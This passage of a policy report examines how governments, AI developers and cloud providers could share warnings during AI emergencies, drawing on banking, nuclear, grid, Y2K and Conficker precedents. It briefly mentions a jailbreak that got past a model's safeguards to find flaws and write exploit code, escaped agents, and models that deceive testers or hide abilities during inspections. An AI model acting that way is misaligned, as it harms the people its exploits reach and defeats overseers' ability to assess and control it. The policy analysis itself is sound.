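A government may also need to warn a developer. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a terrorist group has hired a microbiologist and bought a particular make of industrial spray dryer. If a member of the group asked an AI model how to stop that dryer from clogging, the question would not alarm the developer unless it knew what the agency knew.

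CSET wants government and companies to share such knowledge with each other. When intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies could still teach companies how the agencies protect their own facilities. CSET proposes building on existing arrangements. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, could share more threat intelligence with frontier developers, and the Frontier Model Forum could be the agencies' point of contact for its members. CSET also suggests that a body such as CAISI receive sensitive reports and pass them on, for example by telling the Department of Homeland Security when an evaluator finds that models have become better at hacking. This role is similar to that of O'Brien's coordinator, but CSET presents it as one of several light measures that don't need to wait for comprehensive legislation.

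Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks occasional contact won't be enough. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues for an AI threat fusion centre. In US security policy, a fusion centre is a place where several organisations routinely combine their information, so they already know one another when something goes wrong.

Her main evidence is that the government took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 until the end of that month. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak that prompted the removal was, and she says they were playing a "pickup game", making up the rules as they went. She thinks they lacked a shared set of facts and that the episode left them with little trust in each other.

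Hersman expects the next emergency to concern biology, where the problem is worse. Companies and agencies have established ways to exchange unclassified information about cyberattacks, which are common, but they have no comparable channel for biological attacks, which are rare. By 2025, frontier models had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one large benchmark study. Hersman notes that the benchmark measures knowledge rather than the ability to build a weapon. Judging how much that knowledge matters requires information about what real groups are trying to build, and that information is highly classified.

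Under O'Brien's scheme, a developer could report a test result to the agencies, but wouldn't be told to watch for questions about spray dryers. An agency could give that warning in CSET's briefing, if it was willing to reveal its interest in dryers. In Hersman's fusion centre, analysts from both sides could match the intelligence to the questions without sharing it any further. The fusion centre therefore suits the biological example best, though it would also take the longest to set up.

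Security clearances for a few employees at each developer would help in all three cases. But an employee with a clearance can't tell colleagues to block certain questions without hinting at the reason. Intelligence agencies deal with a similar problem by writing a second version of a report that leaves out the sources. The developer might receive only an instruction to review questions about industrial drying, with no mention of the group, and would have to trust that the instruction was worth following.

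Private set intersection could sometimes avoid the disclosure. It lets two parties find the entries that appear on both of their lists without revealing the rest. For example, an agency could compare 200 suspicious email addresses with a developer's user list. If three matched, the agency would learn that those three belonged to customers but wouldn't see any other customers, and the developer wouldn't learn the other 197 addresses. The method works only when the agency knows what to match, so it would have missed the question about the dryer if the user had registered with a new address.

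This favours government leadership, since no private body can collect or declassify intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum could pass on a briefing, but government officials would have to write it.

### Lawsuits and the 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American remedy for companies' fear that a warning will be used against them in court. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the signature of an attack or a software flaw, with each other and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act also exempts the shared material from public records requests, preserves its trade secret protection, and bars agencies from using it to regulate a company's lawful activities.

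In the hospital emergency described earlier, the Act would probably protect the developer when it told CISA that its users were preparing to attack hospital software. It is less certain that the Act would protect the cloud provider when it gave the first warning at hour 0, because shared payment details and heavy traffic are suspicious but might not count as an indicator of a cyber threat. That first warning matters most, because the other companies can't act until they receive it.

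The protection has other gaps. For reports to the government, it generally applies only when the company uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so calling an official the company knows may not count. It protects against lawsuits over sharing information but not over the incident itself, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to block a claim about what its agents did to Hugging Face. Because the protection is limited to cybersecurity, a report that a model can help design a pathogen, or that it deceives its testers, isn't covered unless a cyberattack is also involved.

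Congress has made the Act harder to rely on by renewing it for short periods. Congress let it expire at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and early in 2026 extended it only until 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it since, companies that share threat indicators now do so without its protection. A company can't build a permanent reporting team around a law that may lapse every few months, and its lawyers will probably advise caution whenever it is close to expiring.

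A permanent version that also covered dangerous capabilities and uncontrolled behaviour would remove much of companies' legal excuse for not sharing warnings. It would help both government-led partnership and industry coordination, because it would protect reports to agencies and to rivals. It would also require a statute, so even supporters of voluntary sharing need Congress to act.

### Competition law

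Rivals that talk to one another about safety risk breaking competition law, but the risk depends heavily on what they say. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bars companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety isn't a general excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to prevent cheap and dangerous work.

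Competition law is a weak reason for companies to withhold facts about a danger from each other. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and the 2015 Act explicitly exempts such sharing while it is in force. A developer that tells its rivals about a new jailbreak, and leaves out its prices and product plans, should face little legal risk.

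Shared safety standards are riskier. Companies can usually agree on a test, but a small developer could complain if the large ones designed it to keep newcomers out of the market. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could reduce this risk by letting outsiders help write its standards and publishing its reasons for them.

Under competition law, the riskiest kind of cooperation is an agreement to delay. Suppose five developers learn that their models can all break into water-pump controllers. The law normally allows each developer to decide independently to wait for patches before releasing its model, but a promise to one another to wait looks like an agreement to restrict supply, even if their motive is good. Yet each may be willing to wait only if the others promise to do the same. Companies would face the same problem if they tried to turn their recent calls for slower development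 into a contract.

AI developers could use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask whether it intends to challenge a joint emergency plan. The procedure is much too slow for an emergency that lasts 72 hours, so they would have to submit the plan beforehand. Congress could also write an exemption, or give an agency power to order the delay so that developers wouldn't need to agree among themselves. Competition law is therefore only a small obstacle to industry warnings but a large one to joint industry action, which strengthens the case for a public authority that can organize a common response to a shared warning.

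### Trade secrets and dangerous biology

Developers also worry about what rivals will learn. CSET expects them to resist disclosing advanced capabilities, since rivals can work out where to invest just from knowing that something is possible. But defenders rarely need to know how a developer trained its model. In the water-pump example, the utilities need the name of the controller, the agency needs access to the model, and rivals need to know which test to run. A coordinator could give each of them only what it needs.

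A private coordinator controlled by the largest developers would have trouble persuading a newcomer to submit its best results. A government coordinator faces less suspicion, though its officials may later join one of the companies. The Frontier Model Forum limits how members may use shared information, which helps, but an engineer who has read about a rival's capability can't forget it when returning to ordinary work.

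Warnings about biological threats are harder to share safely than warnings about software flaws. If a model finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, there may be no equivalent of a software patch, and a vaccine could take years. In the meantime, the warning itself could greatly help an attacker.

Sharing the warning with fewer recipients reduces that danger. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients (1 − 0.99^10) and about 87% with 200. But a short list of recipients may leave out the company that sells laboratory equipment or the hospital that sees the first patient.

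The coordinator could deal with this by showing the method only to a handful of cleared scientists. Developers would learn only which kinds of request to block, and public health agencies only which symptoms to look for. Even these instructions would reveal something about the method, so the scientists would have to decide how much each recipient needed.

O'Brien and colleagues give their own biological example, in which somebody improves a freely available design tool enough that it gives real help with designing pathogens. Under their scheme, the government would follow progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures, which would take much longer than patching a pump. A warning would be most useful before the tool became public, but whoever discovers the danger may not learn of the tool until everyone else does.

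CSET notes that government may want to keep frontier capabilities ambiguous while it works out a response, but warns that too much secrecy would cause mistrust between countries and prevent the public from responding. For biological dangers, the coordinator could publish that a danger exists and how serious it considers it, while keeping the method secret indefinitely. Lawmakers could then question officials about the statement, which matters if the voluntary system is failing unnoticed.

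### When the partner is also the investigator

A company that overcomes these obstacles still has to decide whether it trusts the recipient. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

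The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is building the channel for developers' early warnings. A developer could send a frank warning through that channel and find the same document in an FTC demand within days.

The concern is practical even if Ferguson behaves impeccably. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company has told customers that it tests its models in secure environments, its own report of an escaped agent may be the best evidence that the statement was false. Its lawyers will therefore want to edit the first warning, which may reasonably take several days. OpenAI's 29 days show how long a company can take when it wants to give a complete account.

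But the investigation can also put legal pressure on companies to keep their promises, which voluntary schemes can't do. A promise to report incidents isn't legally binding just because a chief executive makes it at the White House, but if a company advertises that promise and breaks it, the FTC could argue that it deceived its customers. This gives the 2026 accords a little more force than their text suggests, though a company that fears such a case may promise less.

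There is some evidence that legal pressure doesn't completely stop developers from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published its report of 9 October after the FTC's investigation had begun. But Anthropic describes the incidents in that report as having minimal real-world impact, and a company that expects investigators to obtain its records may prefer to publish them first. The report is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic would volunteer an incident that could ruin the company.

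A better arrangement would separate receiving warnings from enforcing the law. Ferguson could step aside from the task force's work on reporting, and the office that receives warnings could be legally barred from passing them to enforcement agencies. Reporting wouldn't give a company immunity, because the FTC could still establish the facts by subpoena or from whistleblowers, but the company wouldn't be handing the FTC evidence against itself. The protection could lapse if the company had concealed the incident for longer than a fixed period, which would give companies a reason to report promptly.

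Some conflict would remain, because a government that finds hundreds of people in danger can't promise to ignore the cause. But companies could at least know in advance which office would take the first call and which would investigate later. The administration is now asking for trust while one senior official holds both roles. This weakens the case for voluntary partnership more than the case for government involvement in general.

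## Whether lessons from other critical infrastructure carry over

The banking, power and nuclear industries have all had to persuade wary companies to warn one another, and proposals for AI often borrow their solutions. These precedents are useful evidence, but their strength varies. Nobody can count the disasters that warnings prevented, and rules, technology and attackers usually changed at the same time as the arrangements for sharing warnings.

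### The banks' sharing centre

In May 1998 President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The banks opened theirs, now called FS-ISAC, 17 months later, in October 1999. According to testimony by the Government Accountability Office, the electricity industry followed in October 2000 and the chemical industry in April 2002, almost four years after the directive.

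A bank that comes under attack sends the centre technical details, such as the internet addresses the attack came from. Staff check the details and pass them to other members, without naming the bank if it prefers. In 2012 and 2013, attackers working for Iran flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. According to a later US indictment, there were 46 victims, mostly financial companies, and 176 days of attacks. Members described the traffic to one another, so banks attacked later could set up their filters beforehand. That didn't stop the attacks, and there is no good estimate of how much downtime it prevented.

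Banks have an unusually strong reason to help each other, since customers who lose confidence in one bank may withdraw their money from others. Federal banking regulators also encouraged cooperation by recommending in November 2014 that institutions of every size join the centre. A bank that ignores such a recommendation can expect questions from its examiners.

FS-ISAC now has thousands of members, so it can spread warnings widely but is a poor place to share secrets. In 2016 eight of the largest American banks set up a smaller centre to work more closely with one another and with the government on attacks that could threaten the whole financial system. AI developers and cloud providers could also have a small group for sensitive discussions and a large one for warnings that hospitals and utilities need.

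Banks already have a large information-sharing group, FS-ISAC. In an update to an April 2026 advisory, its *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* passes on lessons from members that have access to frontier models, so a small bank without access can learn from a large one that has it.

### Who contributes and who only receives

ISACs face the collective action problem described earlier, because a company can receive warnings without sending any. A firm that has been attacked may also keep quiet for fear of harming its sales or share price, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*.

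The best figures on how many participants contribute come from a government system rather than an ISAC. In March 2016 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free feed that companies, agencies and foreign governments can use to automatically exchange signs of cyberattacks, such as malicious internet addresses. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the department's inspector general, found that 2 of 188 participants contributed anything in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018.

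A later audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extends the figures to 2024:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
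| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 2022 collapse happened because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped taking part. The 2024 recovery came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. If that company left, the feed would lose most of its content again.

Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. In the earlier audit, 11 of the 17 participants that the inspector general consulted said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Some indicators were false alarms. A hospital that receives an internet address with no explanation doesn't know whether to block it, search its own records for it or ignore it. CISA had no dedicated staff for the feed at the time, and the feed's manager spent half her working hours on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.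 The companies interviewed for the later audit found the feed useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants that the inspector general approached replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

Throughout this period, the 2015 information-sharing law protected companies that contributed. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, but it clearly wasn't sufficient here. Companies also needed a reason to contribute and someone to turn their contributions into advice.

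An important difference with AI is that about five developers hold most of the early knowledge about frontier models, whereas a feed about ordinary cyberattacks needs many contributors because each sees only a few attacks. An AI centre in which 5 of 200 members contributed would look like a failure by the audits' standards, but it could work well if those five were the developers with that knowledge. It would also depend heavily on each of them.

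### The committee that let companies talk in private

Companies and agencies also need to discuss weaknesses that have not yet led to an attack. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and publish their records, which discourages participants such as water companies from describing their worst weaknesses, because attackers could read about them.

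DHS solved this on 24 March 2006 by creating the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempting it from that law, as CISA recounted in a 2024 notice renewing CIPAC's charter. Under CIPAC, each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had a council of companies and a matching council of agencies. The companies' councils largely organised and governed themselves.

The Trump administration ended CIPAC in March 2025 and explained its reasons only vaguely. This created something like an experiment, since the legal protection for private meetings disappeared while the companies and threats stayed much the same. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to several industry representatives, their sectors stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. Many operators also lost threat intelligence and support they had relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS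 to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. The representatives wanted CIPAC back, so they had reason to stress the damage, but their account suggests that private meetings had allowed discussions that public ones could not.

Companies began to organise without the government. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose biggest goal is to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis.

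DHS announced a replacement at the end of June 2026, almost 16 months after CIPAC ended. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) has councils for single sectors, cross-sector problems, industries and regions. The new councils are also exempt from the open-meeting law. But they lack the liability protections that came with CIPAC, and Errol Weiss, security chief of the hospitals' ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that companies had counted on those protections to speak candidly. The arrangement lasts two years unless DHS renews it.

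In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray points out that CISA now approves the councils, their leaders and their members. That could make membership more consistent, or make meetings slower and less frank. A company may hesitate to criticise an agency that decides whether it can attend.

For AI, the most useful change is the industry councils. Murray notes that cloud providers and data centre operators serve many sectors at once and did not clearly fit anywhere in the old structure. A council of these companies and AI developers could agree in advance whom a provider should call about suspicious accounts. The notice does not create such a council, so someone would have to propose one and CISA would have to approve it.

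### CISA's operational partnership

CIPAC's councils mostly planned and advised. In August 2021 CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to work with companies during incidents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among its first members, so the largest cloud providers have had a direct channel to CISA for five years.

CISA was using the channel within months. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component in a huge number of programs, and CISA exchanged findings with security companies and cloud providers through the collaborative. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, wrote in July 2022 that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. The collaborative deserves a little of the credit, but thousands of engineers who had never heard of it were also patching their systems.

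Reviews since then have been mixed. In 2024 CISA's committee of outside advisers urged it to clarify the collaborative's purpose and membership criteria, which suggests that growth had blurred both. A more basic problem is the lack of performance measures for information sharing, which GAO raised in *National Cybersecurity Strategy Needs to Address Information Sharing Performance Measures and Methods* (2023). If nobody records how quickly a warning arrived or what the recipient did with it, even a successful partnership can't show that it works when budgets are tight.

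In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI security through the collaborative. Companies can adopt its processes voluntarily, but the playbook would be little help in something like the hospital emergency if the person named in it had left. Keeping those people in place is the hard part. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said that staff cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder to know with whom to share intelligence.

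### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

Nuclear operators have exposed their mistakes to their peers since 1979, a practice that none of the arrangements so far calls for. In March of that year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to it.

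About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. It watches people work, writes a report and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grade, but the chief executives of the other companies learn it when they meet. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face peers who know that an accident there could close their own plants.

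Other parties strengthen the pressure:

- Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together, insures plants against damage. It requires membership of INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them, up to roughly $160 million per reactor.
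- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can shut a plant.

Joseph Rees shows in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much the nuclear industry's peer inspectors depended on the regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then gave the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

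Safety improved greatly over the same period. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage as it grew.

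Safety also made nuclear plants more profitable, because fewer shutdowns meant more electricity to sell. American plants went from producing 56% of their maximum output in 1980 to 88% in 2000. An AI developer may likewise benefit from making its agents more reliable, since customers want agents that follow instructions, but a month of testing for biological risks brings in no such revenue.

A more serious difference is secrecy between competitors. In INPO's early years, each company sold power mostly in its own territory and bought its reactors from one of a few manufacturers, so visiting engineers from another company learned little that would help their employer win customers. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help Google compete.

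After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that offshore drillers create a body like INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organization. It acknowledged that drillers compete harder than nuclear operators and guard their technology more closely. It also warned against putting the body inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but the industry did so anyway. The AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be safer using full-time inspectors with no job to return to at a rival than employees visiting from other developers.

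### The power industry's GridEx exercises

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has run an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. For two days, utilities respond from their own control rooms and offices to simulated cyber and physical attacks. In a separate session, executives and senior officials discuss a crisis too large for any one company to handle. The number of organisations taking part rose from 75 in 2011 to 526 in 2019.

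GridEx has led to at least one lasting change. After the 2015 exercise and real attacks on Ukraine's grid, American utilities set up a programme to lend one another cybersecurity experts in an emergency, as they had long lent repair crews after storms. If attackers used a developer's AI model against a hospital group, an equivalent programme for AI would let the developer send engineers to help, under contracts and confidentiality terms signed in advance.

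Participation in GridEx grew partly because compulsory rules encouraged it. NERC, which a federal regulator supervises, can fine companies for breaking its standards. One standard requires important operators to test their cyber incident response plans at least every 15 months, and GridEx is a convenient way to do that. By contrast, recent AI exercises have mostly been one-off events for officials or small groups of executives.

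No cyberattack has yet caused a large blackout in the United States, so nobody knows whether the GridEx exercises would shorten one. Their two-year cycle suits a grid whose equipment lasts for decades, but AI developers release new models every few months. By 2028, a model might be able to do in an hour what planners rehearsing in 2026 expected to take attackers days.

### The Year 2000 disclosure law

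Congress once quickly removed a similar fear of lawsuits. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. Companies needed to know which products would fail, but a supplier that answered honestly risked being sued if its answer turned out to be wrong.

President Clinton proposed a remedy in July 1998 and signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on 19 October. If a manufacturer labelled a statement as a readiness disclosure and wrote that its hospital pumps would probably work, patients harmed by a pump generally couldn't use the statement in court to prove that the pump was faulty, though they could use other evidence. A company remained liable if it knowingly misled people. The Act also relaxed competition law for firms that worked together on the problem, and it let agencies gather information under a promise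 not to publish it or use it against the company that supplied it.

The date passed with only minor failures, after the United States had spent around $100 billion on repairs. The Act gave companies legal protection, but its contribution is hard to isolate because securities regulators were also pressing listed companies to disclose their readiness. The economist John Quiggin later pointed out that countries that did far less to prepare also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the danger was exaggerated.

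The design of the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act still suits AI well. The Act limited companies' liability for what they disclosed about Y2K faults, but not for harm the faults caused. A developer's lawyers would want the same distinction before they let engineers report an escaped agent. Passing a similar law for AI would be harder. Congress was dealing with a known deadline, a single kind of fault and no adversary, and it could let the protection lapse in 2001 because the problem would be over by then. Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe might happen, and an AI law would have to cover faults that nobody has described yet.

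### The volunteers against Conficker

The closest precedent for a runaway AI system is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Within months it had infected millions of computers in almost every country, and whoever controlled them could have used them all at once to attack a target.

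Infected machines looked for instructions on websites whose names the worm calculated from the date. The first versions generated 250 names a day. Researchers worked out the formula, and a group that included Microsoft, security companies, universities and the operators of internet addresses registered or blocked the names before the worm's author could use them. The group announced itself in February 2009. In March, a new version began generating 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national and general domains, and the group persuaded registries around the world to block those too.

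*Lessons Learned*, the group's own DHS-funded review, published in 2011, lists keeping the worm's author from taking control of the infected machines as the group's main success, and not cleaning those machines as its main failure, since millions still carried the worm. The volunteers could block a website, but they had no authority over other people's computers and no practical way to reach most of the owners. They also got little help from the government, whose contribution one participant described as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

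The success was incomplete because the newer version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines. In April 2009, its author used this route to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus protection.

The response to the Conficker worm is good evidence that rivals can organise across borders within weeks, without a law, when they can all see the same threat and none of them caused it. It also shows how soon such a group reaches the limits of its power. The worm's author needed weeks to answer each defensive move. An AI system that could rewrite its own methods might need only minutes, too fast for volunteers who have to telephone 100 registries.

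### Comparing the conditions

The precedents differ in the conditions that seem to have made them work. Frontier AI doesn't match any of them closely.

| | Who takes part | Who bears the losses | Regulator in the background | Pace of technical change | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' ISAC | Thousands of firms | Each victim, but panic can spread | Strong | Fast | Criminals and hostile states |
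| INPO | Dozens of operators | Largely shared, by insurance and law | Strong | Slow | None; the danger is error |
| GridEx | Hundreds of organisations | Shared through a connected grid | Strong | Slow | Invented attackers |
| Year 2000 law | Almost every firm | Mostly each firm and its customers | Moderate | One known fault | None |
| Conficker group | Dozens of volunteers | Mostly owners of infected machines | None | Weeks | A human author who adapts |
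| Frontier AI | About five leading developers, a few large cloud providers, thousands of possible victims | Mostly outsiders | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU | Months | People who misuse a model, or the model itself |

The small number of AI developers favours a body like the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Five chief executives can know one another's records, and it would be obvious if one refused to take part. But the people who need warnings are as numerous as the members of the banks' Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), so a group made up only of developers would still need a way to reach them.

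How losses are shared is the condition that lawmakers could most easily change. Suppose a law made the five leading developers share the cost of any AI disaster equally. If a weakness at one of them created a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, it would cost each of the others $20 million a year on average. Inspections that halved the chance would save each of them $10 million a year, so they would have a good reason to pay for inspectors and to insist that the weak company let them in. Without such a law, a disaster at one developer reduces public trust in the others but may also bring them that developer's customers.

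The drawback of sharing the cost is that a careless company pays only a fifth of the damage it causes. The nuclear industry limits this problem by grading plants and charging those with poor grades more for insurance. An AI insurer would struggle to set premiums because it would have no record of past catastrophes, and a grade might be out of date as soon as the next model appeared.

Regulators backed most of the lasting arrangements. Bank examiners ask whether banks belong to an information-sharing group, NERC fines power companies that don't rehearse their response to incidents, and the NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The campaign against the Conficker worm had no regulator behind it, but it was short and left millions of machines infected. This counts against purely voluntary schemes, though it doesn't show that a regulator has to run the information exchange itself. Banks and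 nuclear operators seem to speak more freely in their exchanges because they run them themselves.

The precedents apply least well when the adversary is a company's own AI. A bank that reports an attack is a victim and keeps most of its customers' sympathy, but a developer that reports an escaped agent is disclosing a failure of its own product. Among these precedents, only INPO has got companies to discuss their own failings regularly, and it needed insurers, a regulator and a frightening accident to do so.

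Unlike a reactor, an AI model could mislead inspectors by hiding its abilities during a test. If developers use AI agents to handle their email and security alerts, a system acting against them might also see warnings about itself. An emergency channel for loss of control would therefore need to work without AI, even if it is only a printed list of phone numbers.

### The AI-ISAC that the White House promised

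In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration directed DHS to work with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to create an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC), which would share intelligence about threats to AI security across the critical infrastructure sectors. CSET notes that a bipartisan group of senators had already suggested in 2024 that an AI-ISAC might be appropriate.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, called the proposal for an AI information-sharing centre "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline for a launch, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still deciding how to divide its leadership between government and industry. There is no sign that the centre had opened by early December, more than 16 months after the plan. The banks' centre took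 about 17 months, so the delay alone isn't strong evidence of failure, but AI has changed far faster than banking did then.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to build a parallel group later. Parallel groups already exist. The Frontier Model Forum had been sharing information among developers for almost a year when he spoke, and Gold Eagle now collects software flaws. A private organisation at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is separate from the centre the government plans, so a hospital manager searching for the name in an emergency could easily call the wrong organisation.

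An AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the technology industry's IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing centres. That is probably right for sending warnings to victims. A hospital already knows its ISAC, and FS-ISAC has shown that an existing centre can pass on lessons about AI. But existing centres are poorly placed to collect what developers know, because developers have little reason to confide in hospitals or banks. An AI-ISAC could fill that gap if it collected reports from developers and cloud providers and sent its warnings through the other ISACs.

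If DHS opened the centre and did nothing more, the precedents suggest that many organisations would join to receive warnings but few would send any. The centre would depend on one or two developers for most of its information and could lose nearly all of it if one left, as happened to the government's feed in 2022. Unless the centre had its own analysts, reports would arrive without the background that recipients need. Companies would mostly report outsiders who attack or misuse their models, and would share much less about models that misbehave on their own.

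DHS could avoid some of this by reserving its less urgent briefings for members that contribute, giving the largest developers and cloud providers a small, private council, and publishing how long each warning took to reach the people who needed it. It can't create the other conditions by itself. A durable legal shield needs legislation from Congress, and the 2015 information-sharing law was again nearing expiry in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026). The article, citing Reuters, also reports that the administration's AI task force had just discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

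Those reports come from victims, who usually learn of an attack last. The AI-ISAC would add most if it also heard from the cloud provider at hour 0 and the developer at hour 10. The banks' experience suggests that both companies might well report misuse to a centre they trusted. If an agent escaped, though, the nuclear experience suggests that the developer would need more than trust to report it, such as an insurer that charged it more for staying silent or a regulator that would find out anyway.

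## Who can order a dangerous system stopped, and whether it would stop

Sometimes the only useful response to a warning is to switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic shut down its two newest models, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation. This is the best evidence so far of how a forced shutdown works, although it was an easy case.

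### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The general public could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only the selected defenders in Project Glasswing could use it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The findings soon reached the government. According to S&P Global (2026), a congresswoman asked at a July hearing about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor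 deny it.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

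Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

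The government's side gave a different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Lutnick gave another reason in his letter, which was his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, in the Miami Herald).

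On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would have to happen before the models could return. Five days later a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order.

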